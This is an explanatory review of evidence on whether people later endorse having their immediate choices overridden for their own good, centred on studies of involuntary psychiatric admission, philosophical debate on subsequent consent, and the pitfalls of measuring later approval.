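# Evidence on when people later endorse having their immediate choices overridden

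## What it means to endorse an override afterwards

Doctors, parents, employers and governments sometimes overrule people for their own good. A psychiatrist may admit a patient who refuses to stay, an employer may enrol staff in a pension they never asked for, or a government may take a product off sale. They often defend the decision by predicting that the person will later agree it was right. Psychiatrists, economists and philosophers have studied whether people do later agree, and what their agreement would prove. Designers of AI systems that act on a user's behalf now face the same problem.

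Psychiatry has the clearest cases. A patient may say that she does not need to be in hospital, be admitted anyway under an emergency order, and later say that she did need it. *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (Gardner, Lidz, Hoge and colleagues, 1999) reports interviews with patients at two American hospitals. Within two days of admission, researchers who did not work on the wards asked patients whether they believed they needed to be there. About a month after discharge, when the hospitals no longer had any legal hold on them, the researchers asked whether they had needed it. About half of those who had first said no now said yes. Yet the patients felt as coerced at the second interview as at the first, and those who had felt coerced showed little gratitude.

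An *override* means acting against, or steering away from, what a person asks for or chooses at the time, for that person's own good. Their *immediate choice* is what they request, refuse or pick at that time. Their *later endorsement* is their own judgement afterwards that the override was right or needed. Their *reflective preference* is what they would want after adequate information, calm and thought. The last two are easily confused, but only endorsements can be observed, as things a person says to somebody on a particular day. People who defend overrides usually want to know about reflective preferences and have to use endorsements as a substitute. How well this works depends on the person's state when they give the endorsement, and even a month later they may still not be calm or well informed.

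The words "for that person's own good" also matter, because few real rules have a single motive. Seat belt laws protect drivers and also hold down everyone's insurance costs, so a driver who comes to support the law because it keeps his premiums down has not endorsed being overruled for his own sake.

### Four possible histories

A person may refuse or accept at first, and may approve or disapprove later.

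| At the time | Afterwards | Bearing on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Approves | The change of mind that defenders of the override predict |
| Refused | Disapproves | The objection stands; these people belong in the denominator |
| Accepted | Approves | No override took place |
| Accepted | Disapproves | No override took place, but it shows whether opinion also moves against the treatment |

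Only people who refused can endorse an override, so the rate that matters is the share of refusers who now approve. Including people who never refused can make the figure very misleading. In Gardner and colleagues' sample, 76% of patients believed at admission that they needed to be in hospital, and hardly any of them changed their minds. A satisfaction survey of everyone on such a ward could find approval above 70% even if no reluctant patient had changed their mind.

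Sorting people by whether they refused is difficult. Of the patients who denied needing hospital, 41% had still entered voluntarily, so they disagreed with the admission but were not legally overridden. They were also more likely to change their minds. Excluding them lowers the share of patients who changed their minds from 52% to 39%. The table also omits people whose refusal doctors respected, because the study covered only admitted patients. Some of those people may later wish that somebody had insisted.

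### The "thank you" theory

The idea that later thanks might justify earlier force got its name in 1975, when American courts and legislatures were restricting involuntary commitment, often to people a doctor judged dangerous. Alan Stone, a professor of law and psychiatry at Harvard, thought danger was the wrong test. Psychiatrists predict it badly, and Stone argued that if the state commits only people who are dangerous beyond reasonable doubt, it moves towards releasing the patients the system can treat and keeping those it cannot. Peele (1976), in a review of Stone's *Mental Health and Law*, describes the alternative, under which a commitment is acceptable if the former patient, rational again, would say, "Thank you for incarcerating and treating me against my will." The treatment had to work, because Stone did not expect anyone to give thanks for confinement alone, and he looked to better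 peer review among doctors to ensure that it did.

Stone's test is stricter than the slogan. Robitscher, who reviewed the same monograph in 1978, quotes Stone as asking whether a reasonable man, given the patient's illness and suffering, would give up some freedom in that particular institution for treatment with a known range of results. Stone also required a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, a decent institution, and an incompetent refusal. The theory therefore combines a prediction of what the patient will say with a judgement about what a reasonable person would accept, and the two can conflict. A patient might never be thankful for treatment that most people would give up some freedom to get, or might be thankful for treatment in a hospital so bad that no reasonable person would have agreed to enter it.

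Interviews with patients can test only the forecast, and for years hardly anyone conducted them. Edelsohn and Hiday, in *Civil Commitment* (1990), recall that psychiatrists and civil libertarians each claimed that patients shared their view of commitment. Both sides relied largely on anecdote and did not seek survey evidence.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, argued that a patient's later consent does not cancel her earlier refusal. But if a reasonable number of patients interviewed afterwards come to approve of being overridden, he thought, that is evidence that doctors may have been right "not to place excessive value on the earlier refusal".

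Evidence of this kind has limits that a "thank you" seems not to have. A doctor deciding whether to override a patient cannot know what that patient will say next month, only what earlier patients in a similar state went on to say. The doctor also learns nothing from their approval if they would have approved whether or not the override was a good one, perhaps because they were worn down or because the override itself changed what they value. Wertheimer set no figure for a "reasonable number", and it is not obvious that 39% is one. The threshold presumably depends on how much harm is done by holding someone wrongly and by letting someone go. Even a high rate would not remove every objection to an override. As Gardner and colleagues put it, a patient's later acknowledgement of need may help to justify the admission, but doctors still coerced her.

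### Future-oriented and subsequent consent

Some philosophers have treated later approval as more than evidence. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that a person's own good is never sufficient reason to coerce him, and asks why nearly everyone makes an exception for children. Children lack some of the capacities that a rational decision needs, but that does not entitle parents to interfere however they like. Dworkin describes parents' interference as a wager that the child will eventually recognise its wisdom. He calls the approval they are betting on *future-oriented consent*, meaning what the child will come to welcome, regardless of what he welcomes now.

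Dworkin was wary of extending this to adults because some philosophers claim to be carrying out a person's "real will" and conclude that they are not interfering with him at all. For adults, he asks what fully rational people would agree to as insurance against their own lapses. This agreement is hypothetical and involves no one's actual change of mind. But his argument still relies partly on later judgement. Suppose a man knows the statistics on car accidents and still finds a seat belt too much bother. For Dworkin, saying that the man weighs the bother wrongly partly means that after a serious injury he would look back and admit it had not been so bad.

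In *Paternalism and Consent*, Husak argues against the parental wager with the case of Billy, a four-year-old who skips his vegetables and eats only his ice cream. His father withholds the ice cream until Billy finishes the vegetables. If whether this is right depends on what Billy later thinks, his father cannot know at dinner whether he is acting rightly, and Billy may change his mind several times in his life. Billy may also grow up too stubborn to see the point, or die before he is old enough to have a view, but surely neither would make his father wrong. Husak considers Billy's later opinion irrelevant even if his father could predict it perfectly. He judges the interference by whether it was reasonable, which it clearly is when it is slight, it aims at something valuable and is likely to achieve it, the person is badly placed to decide, and the one interfering has the right relationship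 to that person.

This looks decisive against the view that approval *makes* an override right. It is a much weaker objection to Wertheimer, who treats approval only as a sign that the override was right. Husak himself grants that people are often better placed to judge how an event affected their welfare long after it happened, and treating approval as evidence requires little more than that.

Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, took up an idea that Dworkin had dropped. She bases the justification of paternalism on actual consent, because paternalism needs justifying when it appears to breach a right against interference, and people can waive their rights. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, reproduces the core of her condition, which is that the person explicitly consents beforehand or afterwards, or is disposed to consent afterwards once someone asks her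 or gives her a relevant piece of information. The last option includes people who never expressed consent. It moves the condition some way from later endorsement towards reflective preference and makes the consent less actual than Carter's starting point suggests.

Van De Veer's main objection concerns time. A person has a right until she gives it up, so she still had it when the doctor overrode her, and Van De Veer finds it "surpassingly mysterious" how consent given a month later could have removed it. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, answers that consent at any time amounts to not minding, in the sense of giving up one's claim to complain or seek compensation, and that a person can do this after the event as well as before. This reply makes subsequent consent coherent, but it may imply that the override was still a wrong, because Chwang wonders whether forgiveness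 might be the right word for the attitude, and people normally forgive wrongs.

A harder case is a man who has sex with an unwilling partner, confident that she will not mind afterwards. Chwang grants, for the sake of argument, that this is rape whatever she says later, but replies that sex needs special rules, under which a refusal can outweigh consent given at another time. That raises the question of why similar rules do not apply to confining someone to a ward or medicating her by force.

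### Needed, right, fair, grateful

A patient who speaks well of her admission might mean that she needed it, that the doctors were right to impose it, that they treated her fairly, or that she is grateful. Researchers often fail to distinguish these attitudes, but people can hold any one of them without the others.

The two closest judgments are that a person needed hospital and that it was right to force them to go. A woman may accept that she needed hospital and still think force was wrong because her family could have talked her into going. Edelsohn and Hiday found a related gap among 187 people in North Carolina whom they telephoned six months after a commitment hearing. While 58% now thought commitment had been necessary for them, only 25% thought they had been dangerous, which was part of the allegation on which the state had held them. At least three in ten therefore accepted the need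 for commitment but not that ground for it. The difference between need and rightness also matters for Wertheimer's argument, which concerns patients who come to approve of coercive treatment. Gardner and colleagues asked patients about the need for hospital, and accepting that need falls short of approving of the coercion.

Gardner and colleagues asked patients how seriously others had taken what they said, how much chance they had had to say it, how fair the process was and how satisfied they were with their treatment during admission. These answers did not improve between the two interviews, but belief in the need for hospital rose among the patients who had initially denied it. This suggests that the change was not simply due to better mood, which should have improved all their answers.

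Being glad about an override is different from having no objection to it. Chwang retells Van De Veer's example of a traveller who misses his flight because a gang of hoodlums knocks him unconscious. The plane explodes with everyone on board. The traveller is glad that the gang stopped him, but he can still say that they wronged him and ask for compensation. Conversely, someone may not object to an act he never wanted, as when Chwang told a student who had cited his unpublished draft without asking that he did not mind.

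Later endorsement, as defined above, means judging that the override was both needed and right. Researchers who ask patients only whether they are satisfied or glad are not measuring endorsement.

### Before, during and after

Approval also differs in when it is given. Odysseus gives his beforehand, when he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he shouts once he hears the Sirens, so the crew have his instruction to follow when they refuse him. If the person approves during the event, there is no override. If Billy sees the point of vegetables and eats them, his father has persuaded him and doesn't need to impose anything. Approval afterwards comes too late to guide that decision, so anyone who relies on it has to predict it.

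Edelsohn and Hiday asked about all three. Six months later, 33% of their respondents recalled having been willing to enter hospital, 54% thought they should have been there, and 61% said they would want commitment if they became sick and dangerous in future. The 33% figure relies on memory, so it may understate or overstate how many would have said they were willing at the time.

The wish about future illness shows how approval or disapproval after one episode can serve as approval or disapproval before the next. *Weak Paternalism*, on the Victorian Web, discusses Mill's example of a bystander who seizes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge because there is no time to warn him. If the man later condemns the rescue, the bystander still did no wrong, provided he could not have known the man would object, but it would be wrong to seize the man a second time.

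## How later endorsement is measured

Published figures for how many patients later approve of an override vary widely. Priebe, Katsakou, Amos and colleagues (2009), in *Patients' Views and Readmissions 1 Year After Involuntary Hospitalisation*, cite earlier studies in which 33% to 81% of involuntary patients came to see their treatment as justified or beneficial. Their own figure was 40%. They describe who answered, and how, in enough detail to show how much such a figure depends on the researchers' choices.

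### From 1,570 patients to 158 approvals

Between July 2003 and July 2005, the researchers identified 1,570 eligible patients in 22 English hospitals. All were aged 18 to 65, and doctors had either admitted them under the Mental Health Act or detained them within a week of a voluntary admission. The researchers interviewed 778 of them in the first week. A year later they interviewed 396 of those again and asked whether the admission had been justified, on a scale from 0 ("entirely wrong") to 10 ("entirely right"). They counted any answer above 5 as a positive view, and 40% of the 396 (about 158 people) gave such an answer.

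Patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to approve of the admission a year later. Each extra point of satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale multiplied the odds of approval (the chance of approving divided by the chance of not approving) by 1.27, so three points roughly doubled them. Patients who lived alone had nearly twice the odds of approval, although the confidence interval of 1.07 to 3.55 means the effect could be very small. Patients who had been functioning worse at admission were also more likely to approve, with odds about two thirds higher for every ten points lower on a 100-point scale. Diagnosis and symptom severity did not predict approval. *Perceived coercion*, how far a person feels that others controlled the decision, was associated with slightly lower approval, but not after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

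Priebe and colleagues speculate that people who remember being severely ill may find it easier to see why somebody stepped in, and that people who live alone may value the company on a ward. The link with satisfaction raises the most doubt about using the 40% as a measure of endorsement. It could mean that good early care helps patients see the point of the admission. But some people rate most things highly, both in the first week and a year later, and others may have viewed the detention more favourably because they liked the staff. To that extent, the rating at one year measures something other than whether the override was right.

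### The 382 people missing at one year

*Attrition* is the loss of participants between the first interview and the follow-up. Here, 382 of the 778 people were lost, almost half. Their answers are unknown, but approval among all 778 must lie between 20% (158/778), if every missing person disapproved, and 69% ((158 + 382)/778), if every one approved. The gap between these limits always equals the share of people missing, so narrowing it requires an assumption about what those people think.

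| Approval among the 382 missing people | Approval among all 778 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 40%, as among those who answered | 40% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 100% | 69% |

A majority of the 778 would have approved only if more than 60% of the 382 missing people did, which is 1.5 times the rate among those who answered. That seems unlikely. Of the missing people, 81 refused the second interview and 41 withdrew their consent, and people who resent an admission are probably less willing to discuss it. Another 78 did not respond, and the researchers could not trace 77. *Patient Reports of the Outcomes of Treatment*, a review of survey methods, also warns that non-response can skew satisfaction results upwards. Priebe and colleagues thought the true figure might be below 40%.

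Their baseline data give some reason to doubt this. First-week satisfaction averaged 5.43 among the people who came back and 5.52 among everyone interviewed at the start, which implies about 5.6 for those who dropped out. So the dropouts were, if anything, slightly more satisfied at the start than those who stayed, on a measure that predicted later approval. They were also younger, more often male and less often White, but the researchers found no other significant differences. These data don't cover what happened to the dropouts during the year. About 40% still seems a reasonable guess for the 778, and 30% would not be surprising.

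The 778 were only half of the 1,570 eligible patients, and counting all of them widens the limits to 10% and 85%. Many of the early losses were accidental: the researchers missed 313 patients because nobody told them about the admission in time. But 244 patients refused, and ward staff kept the researchers away from another 117, usually because staff considered the patients too ill or too dangerous. Those may well be the patients for whom the override was hardest.

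Perneger, Peytremann-Bridevaux and Combescure (2020), in *Patient Satisfaction and Survey Response in 717 Hospital Surveys in Switzerland*, tried to go beyond such limits by comparing average satisfaction with response rates across the surveys and inferring how a patient's satisfaction affects the chance of responding. A psychiatric version would need many hospitals with different follow-up rates, and 22 is probably too few.

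### Wording and cut-offs

Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers. In *Bias in Patient Satisfaction Surveys*, Dunsch, Evans and colleagues (2018) randomly gave more than 2,200 patients in Nigeria either positive or negative statements about their care and asked whether they agreed or disagreed. The share counted as satisfied was 95% with positive statements and 87% with negative ones. The gap was as large as 19 points on some questions, evidently because some people agree with whatever statement they are given.

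The tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content may be weaker elsewhere. In *Patient Satisfaction Measurement*, Aletras, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025) randomly gave 400 Greek hospital patients either statements to agree or disagree with or direct questions with tailored answers, such as a range from "very polite" to "very rude". The differences between the two formats were mostly small and went in both directions, and the researchers found no consistent tendency to agree. Patients filled in the forms privately and put them in a sealed box, which may have made them less likely to agree automatically. The study also excluded people with mental disorders, so it is unclear how well the result applies to psychiatric wards.

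A cruder problem is that a questionnaire can leave out a possible answer. *A Survey of 1144 ECT Recipients, Family Members and Friends* discusses a questionnaire from Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists about electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), in which doctors use an electric current to induce a seizure, usually to treat severe depression. When the College asked patients whether ECT had helped them, 77% said yes, 12% said no and 11% did not know or could not remember. The form had no option for saying that ECT had made things worse, so patients it had harmed could only answer no, as could those who had noticed no difference.

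Priebe and colleagues' scale is better because it runs from wrong to right, with equal room on each side. Their question is also closer to endorsement than a question about need or satisfaction. They still had to choose a cutoff for approval, and they counted 5, the neutral midpoint, as not approving. The 60% who were not counted as approving therefore include people with no view either way, and it would be a mistake to report that they all thought the admission wrong. The paper does not say how many people chose 5. If 10% did, approval among people who took a side would be 44% (40 out of 90), and the share who did not call the admission wrong would be 50%. A stricter researcher might require an 8, reasoning that a 6 is a weak endorsement of locking somebody up, and would probably get a figure well below 40%.

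With a yes-or-no question, the endorsement rate depends on whether the denominator includes people who gave no definite answer. *Service Users' Perceptions About Their Hospital Admission* reports interviews at three Irish hospitals, where 42 of 78 involuntary patients said that their admission had been necessary. The paper gives this both as 54% of all 78 and as 59% of the 71 who gave a definite answer.

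### When people answer, and to whom

The Irish researchers asked their question in the days before discharge, while Priebe and colleagues asked theirs after a year. The studies also differed in the question, the country and the proportion of people who took part, so comparing them doesn't establish that approval falls with time. Even within a single study, the approval rate can change when nobody changes their mind. Suppose researchers interview 100 patients and 40 approve. If 20 of those who disapprove refuse the next interview, 40 of the remaining 80 approve, and the rate rises from 40% to 50%. To separate a change of opinion from a change in who is answering, researchers have to compare the same people at each interview.

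After a year, patients who have been readmitted may be judging the latest admission as much as the first. Of the 1,570 English patients, 15% returned to hospital involuntarily within the year and another 11% returned voluntarily.

Research on ECT suggests that patients' answers also depend on who interviews them. *Patients' Perspectives on Electroconvulsive Therapy* (Rose et al., 2003) reviewed 26 studies by clinicians and nine that patients had led or helped to carry out. According to *Patients' and Carers' Perspectives on ECT* (Waite, 2013), the clinicians' studies were much more likely to find that patients thought ECT helpful, and positive views were more common when the treating doctor did the research in a hospital. But the clinicians also asked fewer questions and asked them soon after treatment, so the comparison cannot separate the interviewer's effect from the effects of the questions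 and timing. Rose and colleagues concluded that the Royal College had no basis for telling patients that over 80% of people were satisfied with ECT.

The Irish study tested whether the interviewer affected patients' answers. Researchers randomly assigned each patient to either a clinician from outside the treatment team or a "service user–researcher" who had experienced mental health difficulties, and the interviewers told patients which they were. Among involuntary patients, 61% of those interviewed by service user–researchers and 58% of those interviewed by clinicians said their admission had been necessary. With only 71 answers to compare, a true difference of 20 points in either direction would be hard to rule out. The interviewer had a clearer effect on who agreed to take part. Involuntary patients declined 31% of the time when a service user–researcher asked for their consent and 14%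 of the time when a clinician did. Perhaps they found it harder to say no to a doctor or nurse. If so, the clinicians' sample included more people who were reluctant to take part.

*Does It Matter Whether the Recipient of Patient Questionnaires in General Practice* reports a randomised trial with a larger separation between the person giving care and the person reading the answers. Patients who returned their questionnaires to their own family doctor's practice were no less satisfied than those who returned them to an independent researcher.

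Unlike a family doctor's patients, detained patients have a reason to express approval if they think it will get them home sooner. *Psychometric and Qualitative Assessment of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire-8* describes a milder form of this problem, in which people who depend on a scarce service may hold back criticism for fear of losing access to it. In *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which covers ten European countries, 152 of the 1,353 patients interviewed at three months were still in hospital. Even if all 152 said they approved without meaning it, excluding them would lower approval only from 63% to 58%. The Irish interviews all took place before discharge, so this incentive could have affected any of the answers. Discharged patients still have some reason to express approval, because they know that doctors can detain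 them again.

### Who had objected in the first place

Priebe and colleagues did not ask patients at the start whether they thought the admission was justified, so the 40% figure does not measure how many changed their minds. Legal status is a poor measure of whether a patient objected. *Psychiatric Patients' Attitudes Towards Being Hospitalized* reports that almost a third of involuntarily admitted patients in Norway said they wanted admission. Including such patients inflates the apparent number who changed their minds.

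The effect could be large. Suppose 30% of the 396 English patients, or 119 people, had wanted admission. If 92% of them approved a year later, the same share as the voluntary patients in the Irish study who called their admission necessary, they would account for 109 of the 158 approvals. That would leave 49 approvals among the 277 real objectors, or 18%. This estimate may be too low. English patients who had entered voluntarily before doctors detained them approved about as often as everyone else (42% against 40%), so early willingness may predict later approval less well than the Irish figure suggests. If it didn't predict approval at all, the rate among objectors would be 40%.

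Researchers could settle this by asking patients at the start and then re-interviewing only those who object. But people's answers vary from day to day, and somebody who gives an extreme answer today will probably give a milder one next time, even if their underlying opinion stays the same. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. If ratings have the same average and spread at both interviews, a person's expected second rating is roughly

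second rating = average + *r* × (first rating − average),

where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. With an average of 5 and an *r* of 0.6, patients who first answered 0 will average about 2 the next time. Anyone who followed only these strong objectors would see a two-point improvement that had nothing to do with the override.

The same thing happens with yes-or-no answers. Suppose that 760 of 1,000 patients think they need to be in hospital and 240 think they don't, and that each has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer at each interview. At the first interview 292 say no, including 76 who think they do need to be there. At the second, 90 of those 292 say yes, so 31% of the objectors appear to have changed their minds when nobody has. Random error of this kind moves equal numbers in each direction, so another 90 patients move from yes to no. Researchers can therefore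 check for it by interviewing everyone again. In Gardner and colleagues' study, about half of the objectors moved to yes and hardly any of the other patients moved to no, which is not the pattern that random error would produce.

### Ratings and choices

A rating has no consequences for the person giving it, and two people who both answer 7 may mean quite different things. Researchers can instead ask whether somebody would choose the same thing again. Waite describes a survey that Philpot and colleagues posted to 108 patients six weeks after a course of ECT. Of the 43 who answered this question, 19 would have ECT again, 7 possibly would and 17 never would. The favourable share is 44%, or 60% if the 7 are included. Among 19 patients who had just had their first course, only 4 said they would definitely have ECT again. Most of the definite yeses therefore came from people who had had ECT before,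 and somebody who hated a first course is less likely to have gone back for a second.

People are less likely to answer out of politeness when asked whether they would choose the same treatment again, but their answers may not show whether they endorse the earlier decision. A woman may think doctors were right to detain her but refuse to be detained again because she now recognises the early signs and plans to get help sooner. A man may accept a second course of treatment because nothing else works, yet still think it was wrong to force the first one on him. The choice is also usually hypothetical. Signing instructions for the next episode would be much better evidence than ticking a box for "would have it again", which carries no commitment.

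*Willingness to pay* is the most a person would give up to have something, and it is negative if they would pay to avoid it. Unlike a count of approvals, it reflects how strongly people feel. Suppose six people would each pay £1 to keep a rule and four would each pay £10 to abolish it. The rule has 60% approval, yet the group would pay £34 more to abolish it than to keep it. Economists have run payment experiments on nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that steer choice without removing options or materially changing their cost.

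Willingness to pay would be a poor measure of whether patients later endorse their detention. Rich patients could offer more than poor ones for the same relief, and some people would refuse on principle to buy back their liberty. It would be wrong to record that refusal as a value of zero. Even for milder overrides, what people would pay now can differ from what they think of the original decision. A gambler whose bank blocked her card may be unwilling to pay to keep the block once she has stopped gambling, but still believe that she needed it.

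## Involuntary psychiatric admission

In *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, Gardner and colleagues asked patients about their admission while the patients were still refusing it, then asked them again once they were home. Few other researchers have done this, so these interviews are the best place to start.

### The patients who said no

Between July 1992 and August 1994, researchers interviewed 433 newly admitted patients at university hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, 293 admitted voluntarily and 140 under emergency orders. They interviewed about 270 of them again after discharge. Most of the others could not be found, but the patients missed had been no more likely than those reached to deny needing hospital care. In both interviews, 262 patients answered the question about whether they needed it.

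| At admission | Later said they had needed it | Later said they had not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they needed hospital | 189 | 9 | 198 |
| Said they did not | 33 | 31 | 64 |

So 52% of the refusers changed their minds, against 5% of the others. To check for random error, which would move about equal numbers each way, the researchers used McNemar's test. With 33 moving one way and 9 the other, the test statistic is

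(|33 − 9| − 1)² / (33 + 9) = 12.6,

and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in a thousand times.

The nine who moved the other way also give a rough idea of how much of the 52% is noise. If all nine gave a wrong answer at one of the two interviews, about nine of the 33 probably did too, which leaves a net shift of 24 people, or 38% of the refusers. Some of the nine presumably did change their minds, so the real figure is probably between 38% and 52%.

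Among refusers under emergency orders, only 39% changed their minds. The paper's text gives no matching figure for refusers who had entered voluntarily, but if they made up 41% of these 64 patients, as they did at admission, about seven in ten changed their minds. Similarly, 20 of the 45 refusers who felt coerced changed their minds, compared with 13 of the 18 who did not. Most people under an emergency order presumably felt coerced, and with so few patients it is hard to tell whether the order or the feeling of coercion mattered.

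Most of the patients who changed their minds had already believed at admission that they had a mental illness, and had disputed only the need for hospital. Of the 39 refusers who held this view, 25 later accepted that need, compared with 8 of the 23 who did not think they were ill. (The paper gives the first figure as 76%, but 25 of 39 is 64%. The 76% is apparently 25 of the 33 patients who changed their minds.) How ill patients were seems to have made no difference. Those who changed their minds and those who did not had almost identical symptom scores at admission, and had been about equally likely to be angry.

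### Mood, fear and ambivalence

Patients' other answers did not improve along with their belief that they had needed hospital, which counts against better mood as the explanation. Gardner and colleagues used the same comparison to test whether former patients praised the admission because they feared another one. Their questions covered fairness, threats, patients' feelings about being admitted, and how much influence, control, choice and freedom they had had. Where answers did shift slightly, patients reported more coercion and less fairness.

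This is good evidence against fear as an explanation, because a frightened patient has little reason to praise the decision while condemning how people carried it out. It is weaker evidence against mood, because whether somebody made you go to hospital is closer to a fact than a feeling, and a patient in a better mood could give the same answer as before. The questions about fairness and feelings are a better test of mood. Those answers did not improve either, though the average could stay the same if some patients became less critical and others more so.

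A third possibility, which the researchers could not rule out, is that some patients already had doubts at admission and only admitted them later. A patient whose family is pressing her to go to hospital may say flatly that she does not need it while privately being unsure, then admit the doubt a month later, when nothing depends on her answer. Answers at admission clustered towards the two ends of a six-point scale, which is weak evidence against this, but people under pressure may overstate their certainty. If such ambivalence is common, some of the 52% were never firmly opposed, and their later approval is weaker evidence about overriding people who are.

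The 31 patients who did not change their minds are also hard to interpret. Some may have lacked insight into their illness, but others may have been right. Gardner and colleagues had no way to identify admissions that were clinical mistakes.

### Other studies of refusers

Gardner and colleagues describe an earlier study by Kane and colleagues (1983), who interviewed 75 involuntary patients and chose 35 with strong objections to interview again before discharge. When asked again whether they should have been committed, those patients answered significantly more favourably. Some of the improvement was probably regression to the mean, as the researchers warned, because they had selected the strongest objectors. The patients' later behaviour is perhaps better evidence, since 92% of readmissions were voluntary. This figure is also ambiguous, because patients who resented the first admission may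 have avoided hospitals altogether.

Beck and Golowka (1988), in *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's “thank you” theory*, reinterviewed 60 state hospital patients at discharge. Just under 40 were involuntary patients who had doubted the value of being there, and 15 of these (a little under 40%) now thought hospital had been helpful. This is almost the same as the rate among Gardner and colleagues' involuntary refusers. The agreement is partly luck, because Beck and Golowka asked whether hospital had helped rather than whether it had been needed, and they accidentally reinterviewed more of the patients who had done well.

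Gkolia, Bouktsi and colleagues found a much higher rate in *Patient's attitudinal changes regarding the need of hospitalization*, which followed 65 patients from an acute ward in Thessaloniki, Greece. Of those who had refused hospital, 80% changed their view, and only one patient changed in the other direction. The abstract does not include the number who had refused, so the 80% may rest on very few people.

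| Study | Refusers followed | Asked again | Share who changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | 64, voluntary and involuntary | After discharge | 52% (39% of the involuntary) said they had needed hospital |
| Beck and Golowka | Just under 40, all involuntary | At discharge | A little under 40% said it had helped |
| Gkolia and colleagues | Some of 65 patients | At follow-up | 80% accepted the need |

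A reasonable working estimate is that 40% of patients whom doctors legally detain over their objections later endorse the decision, but this figure comes from fewer than a hundred people in American hospitals several decades ago.

### Approval in eleven countries

EUNOMIA, a European research project on coercion in psychiatry, had a much larger sample. Between 2003 and 2005, its researchers recruited 2,326 involuntary patients in eleven countries, half of those eligible, and asked them one month and three months after admission whether the admission had been right or wrong. As in the English study that found 40% approval after a year, patients answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and only answers above 5 counted as approval. At one month 55% approved, and at three months 63% did.

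The other 37% includes the 11% of patients who chose the neutral 5 at three months, so a little over a quarter thought the admission was wrong. Opinions were often extreme, with 24% choosing 10 and 13% choosing 0.

The rise in approval from 55% to 63% could be due entirely to dropout among patients who did not approve, rather than to patients changing their minds as they recovered. At one month, 1,732 patients answered, of whom about 950 approved and about 780 did not. At three months, 1,497 answered, of whom about 940 approved and about 550 did not.

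Dropout probably does not explain all of the rise in approval, because approval also rose where hardly anybody dropped out. In Poland, approval rose from 49% to 61% while the number of answers went from 138 to 137. At the English sites, it rose from 47% to 54%, with 176 answers and then 175. So some patients do seem to have changed their minds between the first and third months, though perhaps fewer than a comparison of the European averages implies. In Sweden, approval fell from 58% to 46%, but there were fewer than 60 patients at each interview.

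Approval varied more between countries than between the two interviews. At three months, it ranged from 46% in Sweden to 86% in Italy. Large gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, employment, diagnosis, symptoms and whether patients lived alone. Slovak patients, for example, still rated their admissions 1.7 points higher than English patients did. Each country's figures come from a handful of hospitals, but the choice of hospital mattered little in England, at least, where three-month approval was 54% at the project's two London sites and 50% at twenty other hospitals.

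Legal protection might explain some of the variation. The researchers listed seven safeguards, such as a court decision or guaranteed legal support. German law had all seven and English law had one, and German patients approved more often. But Italy had the highest approval with only three safeguards, and Sweden had the lowest with five. The researchers chose these seven after seeing the results, and none of the other national features they considered, including spending and overall rates of involuntary admission, was clearly related to approval. Patients in some countries may give higher ratings in general. Doctors in different countries may also detain different kinds of people, or treat them differently after admission.

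Whatever causes approval rates to differ between countries, a hospital cannot use another country's rate to predict its own. In Italy, 86% of detained patients later approved of their admission, but a doctor who expected the same in London would greatly overestimate approval.

### The reasons patients give

Ratings don't show why patients gave them, so English researchers also interviewed involuntary patients from 22 hospitals at length. Most of these patients agreed that they had been mentally unwell beforehand and had felt out of control during treatment, but they drew different conclusions from this.

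Patients who thought the admission was right often described what would have happened otherwise. A schoolteacher thought complaints from parents would have led to dismissal. Another patient, who had already stabbed a relative's partner, thought somebody would have died. Several said they cannot tell when they are becoming ill, and that if admission had been voluntary they would have refused to come or walked out. These patients endorsed the force as well as the treatment, because they did not believe they would have got the treatment without it.

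Patients who thought their admission was wrong mostly said something milder would have worked, such as visits from a community nurse, counselling or rest at home. One accepted having been unwell and needing care, but still said the admission had made things much worse. They also described harms that lasted long after discharge. One wanted compensation for a lost cricket career. Another, whom police had taken from home in handcuffs, said local children now threw stones at the windows.

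A third group was ambivalent. One patient in it had agreed to go into hospital but was then detained there without a proper explanation. This patient thought going into hospital was right but the detention was unfair. An interviewer who asked only about the need for hospital would have recorded approval.

The disagreement was therefore largely about whether force had been necessary. That depends on what would have happened without it, which neither patients nor doctors can observe, and on what alternatives were available. A patient may be right that twice-daily visits from a nurse would have been enough for her illness, but wrong that her local health service could have provided them.

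Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, interviewed nine patients with schizophrenia in Denmark at discharge. Doctors had admitted them because they needed treatment, not because they were an immediate danger. None approved of the admission, considered it wholly necessary or thought they had been psychotic, and they believed that support in the community could have prevented it. Nine patients are too few to estimate how often people endorse such admissions, but they are the kind of patient Stone had in mind when he argued for commitment based on need for treatment rather than danger.

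### Negative accounts in 279 of 291 studies

*Patient experiences of coercion in mental healthcare* (Nyttingnes, Husum and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of interviews with patients about coercion. It collected 291 qualitative studies, published since 1991, of involuntary admission, forced medication, restraint and compulsory treatment outside hospital. At least one patient described a negative experience in 279 of the studies, a positive one in 167, and a mixed one in 166.

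It would be easy to read this as 96% of patients objecting, and Nyttingnes and colleagues warn against it. They counted studies, and one unhappy patient was enough. Where they could count the patients, there were about 19 to a study. Suppose that only 15% of patients had anything bad to report. The chance that a group of 19 would include at least one of them is

1 − 0.85¹⁹ ≈ 95%.

So even a fairly small minority could put a negative account in nearly every study.

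Only 57% of studies reported positive accounts, which is harder to explain because these accounts had to meet the same easy standard. If half of all patients were glad of what had happened to them, almost every group of 19 should have included at least one who was. Perhaps unhappy patients are more willing to give long interviews, or researchers interested in harm leave out the happier remarks. Patients who think an admission was right may also seldom describe it as a positive experience.

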